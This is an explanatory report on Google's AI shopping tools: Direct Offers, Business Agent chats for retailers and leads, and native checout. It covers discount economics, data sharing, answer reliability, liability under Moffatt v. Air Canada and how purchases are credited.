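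A preview of possible bundles would help. Retailers that create an ordinary percentage or money-off promotion in Merchant Center can already see roughly how it will look in Search before they submit it, according to Google's *Get started with Promotions*. Previewing every bundle that Gemini might build would be harder, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of products. Ten eligible products make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible sets of three, before adding any choice of discount.

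### Still a pilot in autumn 2026

In May, Adegbola wrote that Direct Offers "remains in pilot for U.S. advertisers", and PPC Land still described the format as a pilot in July. Google's product page, however, says AI Max and Performance Max advertisers can create the offers themselves, and it does not mention a pilot. Both descriptions may be right if Google has built the controls but opened them only to some accounts.

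On 7 October, Adegbola reported that Google Ads was testing a Direct Offer asset that lets advertisers show targeted promotions to "high-intent shoppers" in AI Mode. Google Ads already had promotion assets for ordinary ads. According to Google's *About promotion assets*, these place up to two lines about a sale below a search ad, sometimes with a bold label such as "Back-to-school", and also run on YouTube. A Direct Offer asset would put AI Mode deals in a similar place in the advertiser's account, making the format easier to offer widely. Google does not appear to have announced a general release of the asset by early December.

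### Google's other discount tools

Google had several ways to advertise a discount before Direct Offers, and they differ mainly in who sets the deal and who can get it.

Google requires ordinary Merchant Center promotions to be open to anyone who shops on Google, and it bans deals for limited groups, such as military discounts and birthday offers. The discount must be at least $5 or 5%, and no promotion may run for more than six months. Google checks each promotion before it appears, usually within 12 to 24 hours of its start time. A Direct Offer, as Srinivasan described it, can go to a single shopper, which raises questions of fairness.

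Automated discounts give Google's software the most freedom over price. According to Google's *About automated discounts*, the retailer chooses which products to include and sets a minimum price for each. If a product sells for $100 and the minimum is $70, the software can advertise it at any price from $70 to $95. It estimates how many people would see, click on and buy the product at different prices, then picks prices that should raise the retailer's gross profit across its whole product range, revising them several times a day. At any time, it typically discounts 10% to 40% of the chosen products, usually by no more than 20%. Only people who click the ad see the lower price on the retailer's site.

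To do this, Google needs to know what the products cost the retailer. Google's *Set up automated discounts* asks retailers for the cost of each product and does not let them set a minimum price below it. To save time, retailers can instead enter an estimated profit margin for a group of products, though Google warns that this makes its profit estimates less accurate. Google's public descriptions of Direct Offers do not mention product costs. Unless Google collects them in some other way, its AI can judge whether a discount is likely to produce a sale but not whether that sale would be profitable.

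In automated promotions, Google copies deals from the retailer's own website. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Ads Automated Promotions* (2026) reported on Google's help page for the feature in September. In Google's example, a shop advertises 20% off black sweaters on its site, and Google's software finds the deal and adds it to the shop's search ads. Google emailed some advertisers to say the feature would start on 12 October, according to *Google Ads will auto-apply website coupons to some campaigns from October 12* (Rijo, 2026). It covers Search and Performance Max campaigns that show a business address and don't already have a promotion attached.

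Google switches automated promotions on by default, and retailers can turn them off only for the whole account. They can manage individual promotions in Google Ads, but each one is listed there only after someone has seen it in an ad, so shoppers may see which deal Google copied before the retailer does. Google re-checks the offers within 24 hours, so an ad could briefly show one that has ended. Retailers that want exact control can upload their own promotions, which stops Google from adding automated ones to the campaigns that use them.

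| | Direct Offer | Merchant Center promotion | Automated discount | Automated promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the deal | Retailer; Gemini may combine parts | Retailer | Google's software, above the retailer's minimum price | Retailer, on its own website |
| Who gets it | Shoppers whom Google's AI selects | Anyone | People who click the ad | Anyone the website offer covers |
| Where it appears | AI Mode | Search, Shopping tab and other Google services | Shopping ads | Search and Performance Max ads |
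| On by default | No | No | No | Yes, in eligible campaigns |

Repeating a public deal in an ad is much less risky for a retailer's margins than choosing a private one. The black sweaters are already 20% off for everyone who visits the shop's website, so the ad only makes the discount better known. A Direct Offer gives the shopper a discount they would not otherwise have had, so the retailer needs to know whether the shopper would have bought without it.

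### The retailer's arithmetic

At 20% off, the $100 rug sells for $80 and the retailer's margin falls from $40 to $20. If every buyer gets the discount, the retailer has to sell twice as many rugs to make the same profit before ad costs. It would have to sell a third more at 10% off and four times as many at 30% off.

A Direct Offer can do better because not every buyer has to get the discount. If only people who would not otherwise have bought the rug see the offer, each sale adds $20 of profit that the retailer would never have had. If a buyer would have paid $100 anyway, the offer loses the retailer $20. The average result depends on the mix of the two:

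gain per discounted sale = (incremental share × full margin) − cost of the deal

The incremental share is the proportion of discounted sales that would not have happened without the offer. For the rug, the full margin is $40 and the deal costs $20, so the retailer breaks even when half of the discounted sales are incremental. If 80% are incremental, it gains an average of $12 per discounted sale, and if 20% are, it loses an average of $12.

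Extras and ad charges both raise the share of sales that must be incremental for the offer to break even. With the free $8 pad as well as the discount, the deal costs $28 and the break-even share is 70%. Without the pad, if the discount adds $10 in ad charges per sale, the share is 75%.

Products with high margins need a much lower share of their discounted sales to be incremental, which may be one reason why hotels suit the format. Suppose a hotel sells an empty room for $150 and spends $30 to clean and service it. Its margin is $120, and a 20% discount costs it $30, so only a quarter of the discounted bookings have to be incremental for the hotel to break even. This holds only while the hotel has rooms to spare, because on a busy night a discounted guest may take the room of someone who would have paid $150.

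An advertiser that looks only at its sales reports can easily miss a loss. Suppose 100 people click on the rug retailer's ad at $1 each. Five would buy without a discount, and eight would buy if all 100 saw the offer.

| | Sales | Revenue | Margin | Profit after $100 of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 5 at $100 | $500 | $200 | $100 |
| Everyone sees the offer | 8 at $80 | $640 | $160 | $60 |
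| Only the 95 who would not have bought see it | 5 at $100, 3 at $80 | $740 | $260 | $160 |

When everyone sees the offer, sales rise by 60% and revenue per dollar of advertising rises from $5 to $6.40. These measures, which advertisers usually watch, improve even though profit falls from $100 to $60. With perfect selection, the same discount raises profit to $160. Even if Google's AI also showed the offer to two of the five people who would have paid full price, the retailer would still make $20 more than with no offer.

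This is why it matters what Google's AI predicts. One shopper looking at the rug might have a 60% chance of buying at full price and a 65% chance with the discount, while another has a 5% chance at full price and a 15% chance with the discount. A system that looks for likely buyers would show the offer to the first shopper and reduce the retailer's expected profit from $24 to $13. A system that looks for shoppers whose chance of buying rises most with the discount would choose the second and raise expected profit from $2 to $3. Google's phrase "high-intent shoppers" describes the first shopper better, and Marvin's "incremental conversions" describes the second.

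Google could reply that the shopper with the dinner parties may be certain to buy a rug but undecided among four sellers. A discount from one seller could then win a sale that would have gone to another, which makes the sale incremental for that shop even though the shopper would have bought a rug anyway. This is a good argument for the first shop to make an offer, but it weakens as others follow. If two similar shops each sell ten rugs at $100 and both start offering 20% off to the same shoppers, they may still sell about ten each, at half the margin. The shoppers gain, and so does Google if the offers bring it more clicks.

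Some effects also take longer to appear. A discount on one rug may bring in a customer who later buys a second at full price, which would make the offer worth more than $20. Regular customers may also learn to ask AI Mode for a deal before they buy, which would make the offer worth less. A retailer would have to follow its customers for months to measure these effects.

### Evidence on incremental sales

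Neither Google nor any of the brands it has named appears to have published figures on incremental sales from Direct Offers. Google said in July that the pilot was "gaining momentum", according to PPC Land. That may mean that more advertisers had joined or that shoppers were using more of the offers, but it does not show what those shoppers would have done without them.

The standard way to find out is to withhold the offer at random. Google could take 20,000 shoppers who qualify for the rug discount, show it to a random half and compare the two groups. If 800 people bought with the offer and 500 without it, the offer would have produced 300 extra sales, or 37.5% of the 800 discounted sales, which is below the 50% the rug retailer needs. The retailer's margin would be $16,000 with the offer and $20,000 without it, so it would do better to stop the offer or use a better system to choose who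 sees it.

A retailer can't easily run this test alone, because Google decides who sees the offer. The retailer can count uses of the promo code, which gives the 800 but not the 500. It could also switch the offer off every other week and compare total sales, but holidays, stock problems and rivals' promotions would make the result less reliable, especially if AI Mode brings in only a small part of its business.

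In May 2026, Google told advertisers that experiments to measure incremental results were coming soon worldwide, for many types of campaign and with smaller budgets than before. For Direct Offers, the useful experiment would remove only the discount from the ad. An experiment that removed the whole ad would measure the combined effect of the ad and the discount, and the retailer might credit the 20% discount with sales that the ad would have brought in at full price.

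## How a Business Agent answers shoppers

A retailer using a Business Agent tries to close a sale by answering the question that is holding the shopper back, rather than by cutting the price as it would with a Direct Offer. The chat is currently free for retailers, according to Igniting Business' *What Is Business Agent in Google Merchant Center?*, written by the head of a US web agency that sets up agents for its clients. The main risk for the retailer is that Google's model writes the answers, but they appear under the retailer's name.

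### From question to answer

To ask a store's Business Agent a question, a shopper searches Google for the store's name. The results include the store's brand profile, a panel that can show pictures, videos, customer reviews, promotions and shipping policies, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported when Google introduced the profiles. The shopper clicks "Ask" in the panel and types the question. One of Google's sample questions, for a tile shop, is how many boxes of tiles a shopper needs for a 20-square-foot kitchen backsplash.

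Someone who searches for "white wall tiles" without naming a shop would not reach the chat this way. Google told the Chamber that more than 40% of shopping searches mention a brand or retailer. The share that could lead to a chat is probably smaller, because people who search for a brand of trainers are not always looking for the brand's own shop.

Gemini draws on the shop's website and Merchant Center account, which holds the product feed. Google has not published how the system finds the relevant passages. Assistants of this kind usually search the business's material for text related to the question, then give that text to the language model to write an answer from, a process developers call grounding.

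Google doesn't answer its tile question, but an invented product shows what the model needs to answer it. Suppose the tiles measure 3 by 6 inches and come 80 to a box. Each tile covers an eighth of a square foot, so a box covers 10 square feet and two boxes exactly cover the 20-square-foot wall. But people commonly buy about 10% extra because they cut tiles to fit around corners and sockets, and break a few. The shopper therefore needs 22 square feet of tile, which takes three boxes.

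In January 2026, Google added retailers' websites to the agent's sources. This mattered because the product feed may well include the number of tiles in a box, but the advice to buy extra is more likely to be in a buying guide on the shop's website. An agent that read only the feed could do the arithmetic correctly and still leave the shopper short of tiles.

The agent then replies in the chat in the shop's chosen tone. Google automatically copies any particular tone it detects on the shop's website. A discount warehouse's agent might reply in one line and a design studio's might add a friendly remark about the kitchen, but both should recommend three boxes.

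### What the retailer controls

Retailers can preview the agent's tone, greeting, suggested questions and colours before saving them. Igniting Business found that retailers pick the greeting from a preset list and select three suggested questions. They can add a phone number, an email address and a link to their own live chat. The agency urges clients to fill in these details so shoppers can reach a person when the agent can't help.

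Some of these settings have changed since the launch. In January, Google told retailers to "write" a greeting, according to the set-up steps that Search Engine Roundtable copied that month. Google now tells them to "choose" one. The January steps also didn't include a setting for tone of voice, so Google probably added it later.

These choices affect how the agent looks and sounds, but not which facts it gives. Google does not describe any way for a retailer to write the answer to a particular question, ban a topic or approve replies before shoppers see them.

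Retailers can influence the answers indirectly by improving the material that Gemini reads. In January, Srinivasan announced new product-data attributes for AI Mode, Gemini and Business Agent, including answers to common product questions and lists of compatible accessories. The tile shop could use them to state that a box covers 10 square feet and that buyers should allow 10% extra. By May, Google had opened these attributes to retailers worldwide.

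To customise an agent, a business must be in the United States and have a verified Merchant Center account, a claimed brand profile and at least 50 approved offers, which here means product listings, not discounts. The minimum excludes shops with few products, such as a potter who sells 30 designs. Igniting Business listed the same four conditions after the launch.

A retailer that has customised its agent can go back to the standard Google-branded version, but Google's instructions include no step for removing the chat from the brand profile. Retailers therefore appear unable to opt out of the chat. A shop that sells prescription glasses or child car seats might reasonably want to, because a mistake about those products could hurt someone.

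Google also has better access to the conversations than the retailer does. Under Google's *Business Agent policy* (2026), human reviewers may read a selection of chats to improve the service, after automated tools remove details such as email addresses and Google disconnects the chats from users' accounts. Google does not describe any way for retailers to read the chats. If 50 shoppers a week ask the tile shop's agent whether a tile is safe for a wet floor, the shop would want to know so it could check the answer and improve its product page.

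Courtney Rose, Google's vice president for retail, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that merchants would keep the customer relationship and all the related data as they adopted tools such as agentic checkout and Direct Offers. That assurance is harder to apply to Business Agent, at least until retailers can see what their customers ask it.

### From a test in 2024 to the present

Google was testing a shop-specific chat more than a year before it announced Business Agent. In November 2024, the search consultant Brodie Clark noticed a "Shop" button beneath some retailers' ordinary search results. The button opened a chat with "Google's sales assistant", which used the data behind the retailer's unpaid listings to show products from its site. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google had added personal recommendations by February 2025 and trending products by June. In August 2025, Google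 tried replacing the "Shop" button with a chat button.

The four-country chat on brand profiles, which Google describes as Business Agent's predecessor, also dates from 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shopping Ask Stores AI Chat* (2025) reports that Google was testing an "Ask Stores" chat in its Shopping service that September, though its writer was unsure whether this was related to the sales assistant.

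By late October 2026, Google had not announced that any of the four additional features Srinivasan promised in January was available in the chat.

| Promised in January 2026 | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training on the retailer's own data, such as size guides and brand guidelines | "Coming soon" on Google's help page |
| Insights into customers and performance | "Coming soon" |
| Offers for related products | Not mentioned on the help page |
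| Purchases in the chat | "Coming soon" |

The missing training feature matters most for answer quality. A clothing shop's staff may use a detailed fitting guide that the shop has never put on its website. Until the shop can give Google that guide, the agent must answer sizing questions from what the shop has published.

Google's *Insights for AI-powered shopping experiences coming soon* (2026) announced a report with a similar name to the promised insights. The report, called AI performance insights, is in Merchant Center and shows retailers how people discover their products in AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app. It arrived in July and gained data on search terms and intent in September, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Merchant Center AI Performance* (2026). It also lets retailers compare their visibility with that of similar brands. Google's announcement does not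 list Business Agent among the services covered, so the report does not appear to fulfil the January promise.

### Business Agent for Leads

Business Agent for Leads puts a similar chat inside an ad. A lead is a possible customer who has shown interest, usually by leaving contact details. Universities, law firms and builders rarely sell through an online checkout, so they advertise to collect leads for staff to follow up.

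Google already lets advertisers collect leads through forms inside ads. Google's *About lead form assets* explains that the advertiser creates a form and attaches it to a Search or Performance Max campaign, and an interested person opens it in the ad and submits their details. The person gets answers later, when someone calls back.

In the chat, shoppers can ask questions before they leave their contact details. Suppose the student in Google's university example searches for part-time nursing degrees and sees the university's ad, with the usual "Sponsored" label. The student clicks "Chat" and asks whether the course has evening classes, what it costs and whether five years as a care assistant count towards admission. If the answers are encouraging, the student leaves contact details and the admissions office has a lead.

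As well as giving the advertiser a person's name, the chat filters people so that sales staff can concentrate on those who meet the advertiser's "compatibility criteria", according to Google's *Business Agent for Leads*. For the nursing degree, these might be a qualification in biology and a start date next autumn. Google does not explain how an advertiser sets the criteria, which details it receives about each person or whether it can read the conversation. The student may not realise that the chat is assessing them as well as answering their questions.

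The commercial argument is that fewer leads can be worth more. In Marvin, in *42 Launches Redefining Lead Generation*, the familiar problem is a marketing team that collects plenty of forms, only for the sales team to find that many are spam or from people who were never serious. An invented comparison shows how filtering could help the university, if it pays $4 a click:

| | Form | Chat |
|---|---|---|
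| Clicks | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of clicks | $400 | $400 |
| Leads | 10 | 6 |
| Students who enrol | 2 | 3 |
| Cost per lead | $40 | $67 |
| Cost per enrolled student | $200 | $133 |

The chat looks more expensive per lead but cheaper per student, and the university cares about the cost per student. Marvin says a lead who has had such a conversation is "fundamentally different" from one who filled out a basic form, but gives no figures for the new format.

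Filtering also creates errors that the advertiser can't easily see. If the agent wrongly tells a suitable student that the course has no evening classes, the student leaves without filling in anything. The university sees one fewer lead and may conclude that the filter is working. With a form, the student would at least have reached a member of staff who knew the timetable.

A chat placed in an ad can reach people who weren't searching for that business. The shopper with the tile question had searched for the shop by name, but the student searched for a type of course and saw the university's agent because the university paid for the position. Everything the agent writes is part of a paid placement, even when it reads like an answer from an admissions adviser. Google does not say in its announcement or sales page what a chat costs, or whether opening one counts as an ordinary click.

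The agent's wording is also harder to check than an ordinary ad's, because Gemini writes it during the conversation. Marvin acknowledges that insurers, banks and healthcare companies need legal reviews and control over their messages, and she describes two new tools for them. With AI Brief, advertisers tell Google's AI what their ads should and shouldn't say. Text disclaimers guarantee that required wording appears in an ad. She does not say that either tool applies to what the agent writes in a chat, although a bank would need that control just as much there.

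The format is in open beta in the United States and, according to Google, in beta in India. Reports differ on where it appears, and Google's account is the safer one to follow. Google announced it for ordinary Search, and PPC Land reported the same, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Shopping Ads, Business Agent For Leads & Direct Offers* describes it as coming to AI Mode.

### How reliable are the answers?

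Google gives advertisers and users different accounts of the agents' accuracy. On its sales page for Business Agent for Leads, it promises answers "without the risk of hallucination" (a language model presenting false statements as fact). In its Business Agent policy, Google warns users that the agent "might sometimes provide inaccurate, offensive, or inappropriate information" and tells them not to rely on it for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice.

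The two pages cover different versions of the tool, but both versions use Gemini to answer from a business's own material, and Google does not explain why only one would have the risk. The warning is more believable because, although grounding reduces hallucinations by giving the model relevant text, the model can still misread that text or fill a gap with a plausible guess.

The agent could get the tile question wrong even without a hallucination. The shop might have changed its boxes from 80 tiles to 60 and updated the feed but not the website. The agent would then have two figures for the same product, and a shopper who bought two boxes based on the old one would be 40 tiles short. The shop would have caused this error, and could prevent it by keeping its data consistent. If the sources were correct but the model multiplied incorrectly, the shop could do little except report the mistake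 with the thumbs-down button.

Google does not publish an error rate for Business Agent on its help page, in its policy or on its sales page for the leads version. A retailer can run a rough test by asking the agent questions from its customer service emails and checking the answers. The test needs a lot of questions, because an agent that gets 3% of answers wrong still has about a 5% chance of answering 100 randomly chosen questions without a mistake. If shoppers asked that agent 10,000 questions a month, it would answer about 300 of them wrong.

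The retailer would also have to repeat the test, because its own data changes and Google can change the model. It makes sense to start with the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm. For the tile shop, those would include whether a tile is safe for a wet floor and whether customers can return opened boxes.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Suppose the agent recommends two boxes of tiles and the shopper runs out before the wall is finished. A third box adds another delivery charge and may come from a different batch, with a slightly different shade. The shopper wants the shop to pay.

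Google's policy for users warns that Business Agent's answers may be wrong and applies Google's general terms of service, but it does not state whether the retailer is responsible for what the agent writes. Retailers that activate the agent through Shopify also accept separate Business Agent terms.

Google's *Shopify Merchant Addendum*, a related contract, suggests how Google prefers to divide responsibility. It covers items that Shopify merchants sell through a Google programme. The merchant handles "all customer or product related issues", and Google takes no responsibility for customer service. This clause is between Google and the merchant, so it does not by itself decide what a shopper can claim from either. It also concerns orders, so it does not address bad advice given in a chat before any order.

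The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced prices some airlines offer grieving relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its reply linked to another page on the site with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow reductions after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

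Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's site is more accurate than another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its information was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

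The reasoning helps the tile shopper in one respect, because a shop could not easily defend itself by pointing out that its product page gave the right number of tiles per box. Air Canada lost its case even though its own page was correct.

In other respects the case is a weak guide. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts, even in British Columbia. Customised Business Agents are for US businesses, which operate under different laws. Moffatt used a chatbot on the airline's own website, while the tile shopper used one on Google's. Google supplies the model for that chatbot, and the retailer cannot edit its answers. Moffatt claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between a business and the company that runs its chatbot.

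Responsibility for what the agent says could therefore depend on whether the shop has customised it. If a shop has added its logo, colours and support number to the chat in the hope of making sales, a court could reasonably treat the agent as speaking for the shop, whatever the shop and Google have agreed. A shop that has never touched the settings can argue that Google put the chat there under Google's branding and offered no obvious way to remove it. The shopper would then have a better argument against Google, though Google would point to its warning.

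University advertisers are closer to Air Canada's position because they choose to run and pay for the ad. A student who turns down a place at another university because the agent misstated the fees could lose much more than the price of a box of tiles.

### When a rival's product would suit the shopper better

Srinivasan compares Business Agent to a sales associate and says it is meant to help retailers "drive sales". Customers in a physical shop understand that role. They expect a sales associate to know the stock and be honest about it, but not to send them to a competitor for a cheaper tile.

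Google's help page for Business Agent does not address whether the agent will suggest a competitor when a shop doesn't have what the customer wants. Search Engine Land's *Google's AI Sales Assistant* raised this question about the earlier test version, asking whether it would suggest competitors as the shoe retailer Zappos does. In the demonstration the article described, every product came from one shop, Kitchen Warehouse. The new product-data attributes let retailers list substitutes for a product, but a retailer has little reason to list a competitor's products in its own feed.

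How much this limits the shopper depends on the business. Lowe's sells many manufacturers' products, so its agent could compare several brands of drill and recommend the best, and Lowe's would still make the sale. Reebok could lose the sale if its agent told a runner that another brand's shoes would fit better. The student is more limited still, because the university's agent can establish that its nursing course is unsuitable and filter the student out without mentioning the nearby college that runs the right one.

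The standard version of the agent is the most likely to mislead shoppers about whose interests it serves. It carries Google's branding, and Google calls its default tone "neutral and helpful". A shopper used to getting comparisons from Google might mistake the answers for independent advice, although they come from one shop's data. If someone asks for the cheapest washable white tile, the agent may truthfully name one at $5 a square foot when a rival sells a similar tile for $2, even though Google's Shopping Graph may well list both.

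A short note at the top of the chat saying that it covers only this shop's products would prevent much of the confusion. The agent could also tell shoppers when the shop has nothing suitable. This would lose few sales, since shoppers would probably have returned an unsuitable product, and it would give them a reason to trust the agent next time. A retailer can test whether its agent does this by asking for something the shop doesn't sell.

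## How an offer or a chat becomes a purchase

A shopper who likes a Direct Offer, or gets a useful answer from a Business Agent, can buy the product on the retailer's website or through native checkout, which lets them pay without leaving AI Mode or the Gemini app. The retailer makes the sale either way, but it learns much less about the customer through native checkout.

### Paying on the retailer's website

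The shopper clicks the offer and arrives at the rug's page on the retailer's site. If the offer is a promo code, the shopper enters it at checkout and the price falls to $80. The shopper then enters an address and payment details and pays the total, including any tax and delivery charge.

The retailer can follow the whole visit, including which other rugs the shopper looked at and, if there was no sale, where the shopper gave up. It can also suggest a rug pad or invite the shopper to join its mailing list.

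Google learns of the sale through a tag, which is software the retailer has installed on its site. When someone clicks an ad, Google Ads stores a cookie, a small file in the person's browser, with an identifier for the click. If the person buys something, the tag reads the cookie and reports the sale to Google Ads, which credits it to the ad. This method misses some sales because the cookie is not always available.

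Some US retailers now have an option in between, called cart transfer. Southern (2026), in *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site*, reported its rollout in September. The shopper fills a cart in AI Mode or Gemini, Google copies it to the retailer's website, and the shopper pays there.

### Paying through native checkout

With native checkout, the rug's listing has a "Buy now" button. According to Google's *Native checkout*, a technical guide for retailers, the purchase then goes through four steps:

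1. Google sends the retailer the rug's product number, the quantity and the shopper's city, state and ZIP code. The retailer's system replies with the price, estimated tax, delivery options and accepted payment methods.
2. The shopper checks the order on Google's payment screen. If the shopper changes the address, the retailer's system recalculates the tax and delivery charge.
3. The shopper presses "Pay with GPay". Google sends the shopper's name, email address, phone number and full delivery address, and the retailer's system returns an updated total.
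4. Google sends a payment token, which carries the card details in encrypted form for the retailer's payment processor. The retailer takes the payment and returns an order number.

The shopper types very little because Google Pay uses the cards and addresses already saved in Google Wallet. Under Google's contract with Shopify merchants, the retailer is the seller of record, so it calculates and pays the tax, ships the rug and deals with any complaint. Google tells retailers in its FAQ that their own terms cover the purchase, as they would on their websites, and that shoppers must accept those terms during checkout. A shopper who wants to return the rug therefore does so under the retailer's policy.

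Some products can't use this route. Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* excludes used, personalised, pre-order and final-sale items, as well as subscriptions and goods that need freight delivery, which might include a very large rug. Excluding used goods rules out most of what a second-hand marketplace such as Poshmark sells, although Poshmark was one of the first retailers with a Business Agent.

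### How the shop checks the discount

A retailer that wants to receive discount codes through UCP first has to declare that its system supports them. Suppose the rug retailer has done so and its code is RUG20. Google sends the code with the order, and the retailer's system decides whether to accept it:

| | Valid code | Expired code |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the rug | $100 | $100 |
| Discount | −$20 | None |
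| Total before tax and delivery | $80 | $100 |
| What the system sends with the total | The name and amount of the discount | A warning that the code has expired |

The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Discount Extension* has separate warnings for codes that are invalid, already in use or impossible to combine with another discount, and for shoppers who need to sign in or don't qualify. Google's *Promo codes and discounts overview* requires retailers to return a warning when a shopper expects a discount and won't get it, so that Google can display the reason. The shopper should therefore find out that an offer has expired before paying, although the offer may already have drawn them away from a rival's product.

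These rules also give retailers some protection against the bundles that Gemini builds for Direct Offers. If Gemini combined more promotions than the rug retailer could afford, the retailer's system could refuse the combination at checkout. But the shopper would already have seen the better deal, so it is better to set the right limits in advance.

The retailer's system also decides the order in which discounts apply. Taking 20% off $100 and then subtracting a $10 coupon gives $70, while subtracting the coupon first gives $72.

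Google has a second method, which automatically applies promotions from the retailer's Merchant Center feed. In an example from Google's *Promo codes and discounts implementation*, a shopper buys $100 sneakers during a 10% sitewide sale. Google's request contains no promo code. The shop's system applies the discount under its own rules and returns a total of $90.

This works well for a sale that is open to everyone, but poorly for a Direct Offer. Without a code, the rug retailer couldn't tell from the example request that Google's AI had selected this shopper for the 20% discount. The retailer might have to give the discount to every shopper who used native checkout, or to none. A code would solve this if Google sent it only for shoppers who had seen the offer. Google's two guides to promo codes don't mention Direct Offers, so it is unclear which method Google uses for them.

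### What Google and the retailer learn

For a purchase through native checkout, Google's documents describe the following exchange:

| Step | What the retailer receives | What Google receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper asks AI Mode about rugs | No data listed | The conversation |
| "Buy now" | Product, quantity, city, state and ZIP code | Price, estimated tax, delivery options and any discount |
| Change of address or code | New location or code | New total and any warning |
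| "Pay with GPay" | Name, email, phone number and full address | Updated total |
| Payment | Payment token, billing address, card brand, last four digits and fraud-risk signals | Order number and a link to the order |
| Delivery | Its own delivery records | Delivery status and tracking number |

The delivery row comes from the Shopify contract, but other retailers also have to send order updates, according to Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center*.

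None of the fields in Google's checkout examples contains text from the conversation, which is reasonable evidence that chat content does not reach the retailer during an ordinary purchase. The rug retailer would learn that someone in Mountain View bought a rug, but not that this person hosts a lot of dinner parties or asked for something cheaper.

Google's guide doesn't rule out sharing the content of a shopper's chat, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked Google what data it shares. The guide shows the risk signals only as an empty placeholder, so their contents are unknown. The Universal Commerce Protocol also lets an assistant pass on claims about a shopper that might unlock a discount. In the specification's example, the assistant reports that the shopper has the store's card, and the shop provisionally takes 5% off $50 of shirts, but it must verify the claim before completing the order.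 The protocol can therefore carry facts about the shopper as well as the order, though this example reveals much less than a chat transcript would.

Requests from Google also carry a recognisable label, so the retailer knows that the sale came through one of Google's AI products.

Google assures retailers in the FAQ that they keep "full ownership" of their customer relationships and data. That is fair for the order itself, but the retailer never had the conversation that led to it. Google also keeps a copy of the order information shown on the shopper's "My orders" page until the shopper asks Google to delete it.

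Google's contract for Shopify merchants limits what they can do with the data they receive. They may use billing addresses and card details only for payments, customer support and fraud detection, not for targeting ads. They may send marketing emails only to shoppers who have expressly agreed. Google says in its FAQ that it plans to add a marketing opt-in to checkout. Until then, a retailer may have a customer's email address but no easy way to get permission to use it for marketing.

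### Does Google charge for the sale too?

Google has not announced a commission on purchases through native checkout. The Shopify contract contains no fee for a sale, and neither Google's FAQ nor its help page on the checkout mentions one. A retailer with a Direct Offer therefore probably pays for the ad but not for the sale.

The evidence is weaker for retailers outside Shopify. They must accept a UCP Program Addendum, which the setup guide mentions but doesn't explain. Search Engine Journal noted in January that Google's announcement didn't include the fee structure.

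A commission could erase the profit on a discounted product. In the earlier example, 100 clicks at $1 each led to eight sales of the rug at $80. The ads cost $12.50 per sale, leaving $7.50 of the retailer's $20 margin. A 10% commission would take $8, so the retailer would lose 50 cents on each sale.

Even without a commission, Google can earn more from native checkout if easier purchases make retailers willing to bid more for each click. For that to happen, retailers need to be able to see which ads produce sales.

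### Crediting the sale to the ad

The usual way of crediting a sale does not work in native checkout. The shopper never visits the retailer's website, so the tag there cannot read the cookie and report the purchase.

If the rug retailer gets 20 orders through native checkout, it can use the label on Google's requests to tell them apart from orders on its website. But it can't tell from the label alone how many of the 20 buyers clicked a Direct Offer and how many found the rug in an unpaid result. A separate promo code for Direct Offers would help only if Google passed the code to the shop.

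Taggrs, a tracking software company, says Google has signalled that it is developing a way to credit these sales using click identifiers. In the meantime, Taggrs recommends that retailers report purchases from their own servers, a service it sells. Its account of the gap is plausible but weak evidence of Google's plans.

Google is better placed than the retailer to link purchases to ad clicks, since both happen inside its own products. If it doesn't, the retailer's reports will show paid clicks that seem to produce no sales, and automated bidding that relies on the same data will bid too little for ads that are working. If Google does credit the sales, retailers will have to trust its count, because they have no website visit to compare it with.

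### What the retailer gains and loses

The main benefit to retailers is fewer abandoned baskets. Google argues on its help page that saved payment and delivery details remove steps from the checkout and may give shoppers more confidence. This makes sense, particularly on a phone, where typing an address and a card number is tedious. But Google gives no figures on that page for how many more shoppers complete a purchase.

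The drawback for the retailer is that the customer doesn't visit its shop. Search Engine Journal gives the example of a retailer that spends $30 on ads to win a customer who buys a $50 product. This can pay off if the customer adds something else to the order or comes back later, but both are less likely without a visit.

Suppose eight people buy the discounted rug on the retailer's website, and two of them add a $20 rug pad that costs the retailer $8. The retailer makes $160 on the rugs and $24 on the pads. If nobody adds a pad in native checkout, the retailer would need 9.2 rug sales there, or 15% more buyers, to make the same $184.

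Google's plans would reduce this loss. In Google's example, a shopper buys a suitcase from the luggage brand Monos, and retailers could suggest packing cubes at checkout, offer a new-member price or enrol the shopper in a loyalty scheme. A rug retailer could similarly suggest a pad, but the retailer still wouldn't learn which other rugs the shopper had considered or be able to show its whole range.

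Google tells retailers that they don't have to accept this trade to stay visible, because native checkout has no effect on how it ranks their products. The "Buy now" button might still draw shoppers away from listings without one. Retailers may also be able to offer both native checkout and their own. *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026) describes a preview image in which a second button, below "Buy now", leads to the retailer's own checkout.

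### How much of this is live

Checkout began in February with Etsy and Wayfair. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Ads Chief Details UCP Expansion, New AI Mode Ads* (2026) took this as evidence that real transactions were going through, but noted open questions about reporting and how retailers opt in. In May, Google said shoppers could soon try more checkout features at Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart and several other retailers.

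By February, Google had heard from "hundreds" of technology companies, payment firms and retailers interested in UCP, but Rijo reported in September that only 26 sites had adopted it. Google still chooses which retailers can take part.

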